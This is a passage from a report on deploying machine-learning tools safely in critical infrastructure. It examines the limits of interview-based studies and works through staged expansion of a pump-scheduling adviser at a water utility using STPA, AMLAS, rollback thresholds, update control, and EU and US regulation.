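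Other suppliers were more open. In the English programme, suppliers attended planning meetings and helped with integration, although this was before the tools had a record of failures to discuss. The external firm that built the marketing bank's model avoided the most complex option and used only seven features so that bank staff could understand the model. A buyer that can't obtain a supplier's internal details might still be able to ask for a simpler model.

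### Conflicting accounts

People in different jobs sometimes described the same safeguard very differently. At the marketing bank, the external project manager saw little risk of human bias in the analyst's check, and a marketing colleague thought the check reduced mistakes. The analyst also considered it important, but said there were not enough tools or guidance to do it properly. The analyst's account deserves more weight on this point because only the analyst had to do the check.

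A similar disagreement arose over the crime-detection models. The data science manager recalled analysts saying that they could not or did not want to work with the output. An analyst described having to learn an entirely new way of working, with too many unfamiliar factors. The developers had involved analysts only once a model was ready for testing, and had described its features in technical language that the analysts had to translate. The resistance the manager saw may have been a reasonable response to a tool that the analysts could not yet interpret.

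Dutch officials and supervisors disagreed about why organisations avoid openness. A supervisor said organisations resist outside review because nobody enjoys being checked. A data scientist said that organisations that try hard to be transparent are punished most, and recalled a mistake whose political consequences were still discouraging openness four years later. If both are right, stricter reporting rules alone might make organisations more careful about what they write down rather than more willing to discuss their mistakes.

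Several of the Dutch professionals blamed unsafe use on a lack of knowledge among the civil servants who work with a model's output. But the interviewees were data scientists, managers and supervisors, and none was recruited as one of those users. The users might have complained about poor training, as some interviewees did on their behalf, or about time pressure and badly designed software. The study is therefore better evidence of how managers and specialists see these users than of the users' actual knowledge.

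### How much interviews can establish

Small samples can reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If a weakness affects 20 percent of organisations, researchers who visit ten at random have an 89 percent chance of including at least one affected organisation. For a weakness that affects 5 percent, the chance is only 40 percent, even if every interviewee reports it frankly. Counts from small samples are also imprecise. Five out of ten interviewees found safety standards unsuitable, which is consistent with a share of about 19 to 81 percent in a wider population.

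These calculations assume random selection, which none of the studies used. Heyn and colleagues relied on contacts at each company to suggest interviewees. One of the two English networks that did not take part had extensive problems with its rollout and felt it had no capacity for the research, so the evaluation probably missed some of the worst difficulties. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. The practitioners thought safety-engineering methods could bring useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. All 30 worked on social and ethical risks and only two were engineers, so colleagues less interested in the subject might have been more sceptical.

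Confidentiality makes people more willing to talk but their accounts harder to check. Stanford's Bits & Watts initiative reports on a private meeting of about 70 executives and engineers from utilities, technology companies and grid operators, who agreed beforehand that nobody would be quoted by name or organisation. Outsiders therefore cannot compare their comments with a company's outage or injury record.

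Many of the interviews also took place too early to reveal problems that develop over years. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) interviewed 13 European practitioners about turning prototypes into working products, and half had four years' experience or less. Few people with so little experience will have seen a model through several rounds of retraining, the departure of its developers and its replacement.

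The main limitation of these studies is that they record the risks people perceive rather than measured accident rates. Interviewees tend to remember recent or embarrassing failures, and they cannot report errors that nobody noticed. Researchers can also influence the findings. Delfos and colleagues began their analysis with categories from system safety and expected the interviews to fit them, so the good fit is only modest support for the theory. The government and bank studies share an author and much of that theory, so their agreement is less independent than it appears.

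Other teams have also reported problems with skills and organisation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' accounts, found that the most frequently reported difficulties were tracing a fault to its source and a lack of skills or suitable organisation. These weaknesses are therefore probably real and fairly widespread, but how often people mention a problem does not measure how much harm it causes. A second evaluation of the English hospitals, described in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, may provide better evidence because it will examine the tools' effects and costs as well as the experiences of staff and patients.

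## Controls for staged expansion

Equinor extended its automated drilling system without doing the evaluation it had planned. To expand in stages, an organisation has to decide in advance how far each step goes, what it must show before taking the next one, and how it will go back if something goes wrong.

Official guidance covers many of the controls needed for staged expansion. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from six other countries, addresses AI in the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. For electricity companies, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) recommends matching controls to consequences. A tool that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, while one that automatically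 disconnects faulty equipment may need a fallback and defined conditions for manual operation. Neither document is legally binding, so each company still has to choose how far to expand at each step and what limits to set.

### Validated conditions for 300 pumping stations

Suppose a water utility has 300 pumping stations and a model that recommends every 15 minutes which pumps each station should run, based on the water level in its tank, expected demand and the price of electricity. In a year-long pilot at three stations, a control-room operator approved each recommendation. The model cut electricity bills and reduced the pressure surges that burst pipes. If it went wrong, it could empty a tank, burst a main or let pressure fall so low that dirty groundwater seeped into leaking pipes. Each station also has an older controller with fixed rules, which starts a pump when the tank falls to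 40 percent and stops it at 90 percent.

The utility first writes down where the pilot's evidence applies.

| Type of station | Stations | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-speed pumps that fill a tank | 140 | 3 |
| Variable-speed pumps that fill a tank | 50 | 0 |
| Old controllers on a slow radio link, filling a tank | 20 | 0 |
| Pumps that feed homes directly | 90 | 0 |

The pilot provides no evidence about more than half of the stations. For the other 140, its evidence covers only certain conditions, such as tank levels between 35 and 95 percent, data no more than two minutes old, and no burst main or major fire nearby.

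The National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning recommends dividing the intended conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and checking performance in each one, so that good results on ordinary days do not hide bad ones during a power dip. It also says a program that detects departures from those conditions must catch nearly all of them without raising too many false alarms. That is fairly easy here because a false alarm only switches a station to its fixed rules for 15 minutes. The adviser would make 28,800 recommendations a day at 300 stations, so with a 1 percent false-alarm rate the utility would lose 288 quarter-hours of savings a day, which it could probably accept.

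### Analysing hazards at the final scale

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson promotes, works backwards from harm. Analysts need a description of the system, including who or what controls each part and what information comes back, and the help of people who know the work. They then follow four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of what the organisation can control.
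2. Draw a diagram of the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive.
3. Find the circumstances in which each action would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise, and write safety requirements to prevent them.

In the third step, the analysts consider each action in several ways.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example for the pump adviser |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | No pump starts while firefighters are emptying the tank |
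| It is wrong in the circumstances | A pump starts against a closed valve |
| It comes at the wrong time | Many stations start filling their tanks at once |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A pump keeps running after the tank is full |

In the third example, a filling pattern that is harmless in the pilot becomes dangerous as the system expands. Electricity becomes cheap at midnight, so the adviser tends to fill tanks then. Each station draws 40 litres a second while filling, and the treatment works can supply 6,000. Three pilot stations take 2 percent of that. If all 210 stations with tanks start together, they will demand 8,400 litres a second and pressure will collapse. The analysts therefore require a limit of 120 stations filling at once, which leaves 1,200 litres a second for the stations that feed homes directly. A conventional program outside the model should enforce this limit.

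As the system expands, operators will not be able to check every recommendation. Each check takes about 20 seconds, which adds up to 1.6 hours a day in the pilot. At 300 stations, the total would be 160 hours a day, or nearly seven people working around the clock, and the utility has two operators on each shift. It therefore plans to apply routine recommendations automatically and refer only the most unusual 2 percent to an operator. At two minutes each, these referrals would take up 40 percent of the two operators' time. If a storm raised the share to 10 percent, referrals would occupy four people around the clock, so a station must return to its fixed rules if its referral gets no answer within ten minutes.

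The "adviser" would be a controller for 98 percent of its recommendations. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a similar shift in a hospital warning system, which in effect becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it. The paper recommends allowing for such changes of role when drawing the diagram. An analysis of the pilot alone would have shown an operator approving every action, a safeguard that will not exist at full scale. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The utility can follow that advice only by setting firm limits on the automatic recommendations.

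### How well does STPA find real hazards?

There is little evidence on how well STPA predicts failures in deployed machine learning. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three systems, none of them infrastructure: a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They checked the hazards they found against published research and expert opinion, but not against a record of later incidents.

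Hong and colleagues used a language model to help them apply a modified hazard analysis method to a chatbot that recommends walking trails. The analysis produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They also identified upgrading the model too hastily as an unsafe action. A long list is useful for planning, but it doesn't show what share of future failures the analysts have foreseen. A better test would be to give analysts the design of a system that later failed, without telling them how it failed, and count how many of the known failures they predicted.

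Hong and colleagues also note that STPA takes a lot of work and needs experts, which is why few developers outside traditional safety-critical industries use it. The case for using it at the water utility is still strong, because the midnight surge could cut off a whole city and the analysts can find it with a diagram and some arithmetic before any customer is at risk.

### Running the tool without acting on it

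CISA recommends testing an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic copies of the working system, and only then in live operation. The utility can start with a computer model of its pipes, where it can safely simulate the midnight surge. It can then run the adviser silently at all 300 stations, recording its recommendations while the fixed rules continue to control operations.

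A month of silent running provides 9,000 station-days of evidence. If none of the recommendations would have been dangerous, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the true rate at 3 in 9,000 station-days, or one dangerous recommendation every ten days across the network. After a clean year at only the three pilot stations, the upper bound would be nearly one a day across the network. Silent running is therefore a quick way to gather evidence, but even a perfect month does not justify removing the other safety barriers.

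It also leaves out what happens after somebody acts on the advice. If the adviser recommends letting a tank fall to 45 percent but the fixed rules are already filling it, the adviser is never tested on the low tank it would have caused. The utility can simulate some of these situations, but others will appear only in live use, and so will the operators' reactions.

### Expanding in limited groups

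Next, the utility tries the adviser at five stations of each new type. Technicians disconnect a sensor, cut the data link and prevent a pump from starting, since these faults might not occur on their own during the trial. If the adviser fails at one type of station, the utility can leave that type on fixed rules and carry on with the others.

| Stage | Live stations | Minimum time | Evidence needed to continue |
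|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 3 | 1 month | No dangerous recommendation at any of the 300 stations |
| New types of station | 18 | 2 months | A safe response to each deliberate fault |
| First large group | 60 | 3 months | Operators answer at least 99 percent of referrals in time |
| Second large group | 150 | 6 months, including a winter | The filling limit works, and staff complete a full fallback exercise |
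| Whole network | 300 | – | – |

These stages provide about 93 station-years of live operation before the adviser reaches the whole network. A hazard that occurs once per 50 station-years would have an 85 percent chance of appearing in that time, compared with 6 percent in the original pilot. If it did appear, at least half of the network would still be on fixed rules. The groups should also be spread out so that a station does not join at the same time as the neighbour that can supply its customers.

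The minimum times matter because managers will be under pressure to shorten them, even though the utility cannot learn from a mild month how the adviser performs when sensors freeze. But the utility has no reason to wait once it has met the evidence requirements in all the relevant conditions.

### Conditions for stopping and going back

CISA tells operators to set thresholds at which equipment returns to non-AI control. The utility should agree on these thresholds before expansion starts, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool.

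| What the utility monitors | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a station's data | Over 2 minutes | The station returns to fixed rules |
| Tank level | Below 35% | The station returns to fixed rules and alerts an operator |
| Referrals over a week | Above 3% of recommendations | The expansion pauses until staff find the cause |
| Stations returning to fixed rules | 5 or more in one hour | The whole network returns to fixed rules |

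The last limit is meant to detect faults that stations share. If each station returns to fixed rules about once a month for unrelated reasons, five or more will do so in the same hour only about once every 18 months. More frequent clusters would suggest a common cause. The weekly limit is a simple check for drift, and the utility would also use the other methods described earlier.

Returning to fixed rules can also create a hazard that would not appear with three stations. Late in the evening, 180 tanks may be below 40 percent because the adviser has delayed filling them until electricity is cheaper. If the whole network then returned to fixed rules, all 180 stations would start filling at once and need 7,200 litres a second, more than the treatment works can supply. The limit of 120 stations must therefore apply under the fixed rules too, with the emptiest tanks filled first.

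The shift supervisor needs the authority to stop the adviser without asking a manager. Restarting it should require a review by people who were not responsible for the decision to expand. The utility should also keep the old controllers and enough technicians until the final stage has run for some time, so that reversing the expansion remains practical.

### Assurance cases and AMLAS

A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The top claim might be that the adviser does not create an unacceptable risk of losing the water supply. A test result or an analysis supports each of the narrower claims below it, such as that the filling limit works. This format makes weak points easier to find because a reviewer can ask what supports each claim.

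*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem in a later one.

| Stage | What developers start with | What they produce for the pump adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The system's hazards and safety requirements | A statement of the adviser's role and the conditions in which it will work |
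| 2. Requirements | That statement | Measurable targets, such as predicting tank levels to within 5 percentage points |
| 3. Data | The targets | Separate data for training and testing, with reasons why they are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The training data | A model and a record of the choices behind it |
| 5. Verification | The model and unseen data | Test results for each target |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the real equipment | Integration tests, a list of assumptions and a plan for monitoring them |

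In the fifth stage of the paper's road-sign detector example, testers add more and more simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its target. The utility could do the same with sensor errors, and the point at which the adviser fails would become one of its validated conditions. The sixth stage matters because the working equipment may differ from the developers' computers. A small device at a pumping station might store the model's numbers less precisely, so testers must repeat the tests there.

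Researchers have applied AMLAS to a tool that recommends sepsis treatment, automatic braking for pedestrians and a wildfire alert system, among others. Its use on a prostate-cancer tool is the most informative about deployment. That tool is in clinical use, where Paterson and colleagues report hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one case, the tool correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the affected tissue, which led the team to revise its hazard analysis.

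The original analysis missed a hazard that continued monitoring later found, so the case is evidence both for and against the method. Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS at the University of York, say the published studies provide some evidence that it can be applied in various sectors, and they are still evaluating how effective it is. Nobody has compared accident rates with and without it. AMLAS is designed mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, and it needs to be combined with safety work on the whole system. The utility could therefore use AMLAS to support the claim that the adviser predicts tank levels well, but STPA would be more useful for finding the midnight surge.

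### Does the evidence expire with each update?

A serious objection to assurance cases is that they describe one version of a model. If the utility retrains the adviser every month but needs six weeks to verify it, the safety evidence will always describe an earlier version. Paterson and colleagues repeat the deployment stage for every update, but they list how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life as an open question. In their three cases, Rismani and colleagues found a related class of hazard, where retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. They say conventional STPA does not typically consider this class of hazard because analysts have mostly applied the method to systems with fixed capabilities.

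The best reply is to make the argument depend on the model as little as possible. The filling limit, the low-tank rule and the old controllers work the same way whatever the adviser recommends, so the evidence for them remains valid after retraining, and only the claims about the adviser's accuracy need new tests. This works well for pumps because engineers can express much of the danger as simple limits on level, pressure and flow. It works far less well for a model that reads mammograms, because no simple rule can reveal a missed tumour. A screening programme therefore has more reason to update its model rarely and test each version thoroughly.

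### Approving, releasing and reversing updates

According to the National Academies committee, most safety rules already require companies to control changes to a system and to test or certify it again afterwards. The committee expects that these requirements will need to be expanded for machine learning, where both the model and its surroundings keep changing. It also wants the people who verify a system to be separate from those who build it and to collect their own test data, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same gap.

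For each update, the utility's verification team could replay the past year's data through the old and new versions and examine the largest differences, starting with the stations that serve hospitals. Approval should cover settings and data files as well as the model, since an oversized data file caused the Cloudflare outage.

The utility also needs to know when a supplier has changed something. CISA says that suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI could give improper advice, and that the customer should control when AI features are on. But Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller electricity companies often lack the bargaining power to get a product adjusted. Small water companies might get better terms by negotiating as a group.

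The number of stations that staff can run by hand is a sensible limit on the size of an update group. Staff could then keep a group running if an update disabled both the adviser and the old controllers in it. If the utility has 12 technicians available and each can operate four neighbouring stations, the limit is 48. The utility could update 12 stations first, wait a week, and then update six groups of 48 at three-day intervals. The last group would receive the new version 22 days after the first 12 stations.

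Gradual release limits the damage from faults that appear soon, but does little about those that need a rare trigger. If an update has a fault that causes trouble once per 100 station-days, the first 12 stations have a 57 percent chance of revealing it in their week. By the time the third group is due, 60 stations have the update and the chance has risen to 93 percent. But a fault that appears only when the clocks change, or in the first frost, could easily remain hidden for all 22 days.

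Each station should store the previous version with its matching settings so that the utility can reverse an update quickly. If the update removed a security weakness, however, going back would restore it, so the station should use its fixed rules until a corrected version is ready. Using the fixed rules also gives the utility time to test an urgent security fix properly.

### Exercising the fallback

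CISA recommends that existing safety and emergency procedures cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI. Like the gas detectors described earlier, the switch to fixed rules can fail unnoticed between tests. If each station's switch has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year, annual tests would leave about three of the 300 switches out of order at any time. If the utility instead ran one update group on fixed rules for a day each month, it would test every station about every seven months, and fewer than two switches would be faulty on average.

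This exercise also produces data that the adviser has not influenced, which helps with retraining it, but it does not test people much because the old controllers do most of the work. Technicians also need to run their four stations by hand, first in daytime with full tanks, then at night. Operators should use the simulator to practise spotting plausible but wrong advice, as well as dealing with a blank screen.

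If an exercise shows that 12 technicians can manage only 30 stations, the utility's update groups are too large, and it should make them smaller or train more people.

### European duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for specific uses on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that an AI system is not high-risk merely because a company in one of these sectors uses it.

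The pump adviser is a borderline case. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Saving electricity is not a safety function, but a failure of the adviser could leave a hospital without water. The Act's introductory text seems narrower. It describes components that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A cautious utility would plan as if the adviser counts as a safety component.

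These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Once the rules apply, a supplier will need to manage risks throughout the system's life and collect and analyse data on how it performs in use. The utility will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the utility has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. A utility that builds its own adviser, or substantially modifies a high-risk one, takes on the supplier's duties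 too.

The Act also requires suppliers to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. That wording could exclude many temporary outages, such as a district losing water for two days, which is serious but arguably not irreversible. The Act does not require suppliers to report near misses, although these are often the earliest warning of a shared fault. The monitoring and reporting rules are in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties, but they concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

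The utility should therefore keep a broader record of its own. It could define an AI incident as any case where a station loses supply while the adviser is active, an operator overrides the adviser to prevent harm, or a safety limit blocks a recommendation. This would avoid the problem Havtil found in Norway, where there were no criteria for deciding what to report.

### American sector rules and pre-approved changes

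The United States regulates AI in safety-critical systems mainly through its existing sector regulators. The National Academies committee notes that the Federal Aviation Administration usually works with developers from an early stage, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tends to become involved in vehicle safety near the end of development.

| Sector | Before wide deployment | After harm |
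|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The regulator approves aircraft designs | Operators report accidents immediately |
| Medical devices | The regulator reviews many AI devices before sale | Manufacturers usually report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days |
| Road vehicles | Manufacturers certify that they meet federal standards | Companies report crashes involving automated driving |
| Electricity | No widespread rules specific to AI | Companies report major disturbances |
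| Drinking water | All but the smallest utilities assess risks and plan for emergencies | Utilities warn customers of acute health dangers within 24 hours |

Only the vehicle reports in this table depend on whether automation was involved. An electricity company could report a blackout correctly without mentioning that a faulty forecast contributed to it. Stewart and colleagues do not expect standards and regulation to keep pace with AI adoption in the electricity sector.

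The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed process for handling frequent updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a plan might allow the maker of a breast-screening model to adjust the decision threshold for a new X-ray machine after a specified test. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. These systems do not need a new assessment for changes that the supplier specified at the first one.

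This is a sensible compromise because the regulator reviews the method of change once, instead of having to choose between freezing the model and reviewing it in full every month. However, it covers only foreseen changes and depends on the specified test being good enough. In London, new breast-screening thresholds met the target at one service but not at the other, so a plan also has to state what happens when the test fails.

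The water utility could use the same idea without a regulator. It would use the standard tests when retraining the adviser with the same inputs and at the same types of station. It would require a new hazard analysis before adding an input, moving to a new type of station or letting the adviser act on more of its own recommendations.

### The cost of delay

The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It also suggests review boards like those that examine medical experiments before they start. Both would take time, and if the tool prevents harm, some people would be hurt because of the delay.

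Suppose that smoother pumping at the utility prevents one burst main per station every five years, or 60 a year across the network. The staged plan provides 93 station-years of use over 12 months, compared with 300 if the utility had switched on the adviser everywhere at the start. In the missing 207 station-years, the adviser could have prevented about 41 bursts.

The plan is worthwhile if it avoids more harm than that. If there is a 10 percent chance that the adviser has a serious hidden fault, and the stages would prevent 80 percent of the resulting harm, the plan breaks even when the fault would do as much harm as about 520 bursts. A citywide loss of pressure that contaminated the drinking water could well do that much harm. A tool that could do nothing worse than waste electricity would not, so it should expand much faster.

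The six months at 150 stations account for 15 of the 41 bursts. If the utility kept the adviser running silently at the other 150 stations through the winter, it might gain enough confidence to halve that stage, which would prevent seven or eight bursts. Halving the first month of silent running would prevent only two or three, and would shorten the stage at which the utility knows least.

Delaying some tools does more harm than delaying others. PRAIM found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI support, so a programme that screens 100,000 women a year might find about 100 fewer cancers if it waited a year. Two radiologists still read each examination in that study, which limits the harm a faulty model could do. A programme that keeps both readers therefore has a good case for expanding quickly, but the case is much weaker if it plans to replace a reader at the same time, because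 that would remove the safeguard that made quick expansion reasonable.
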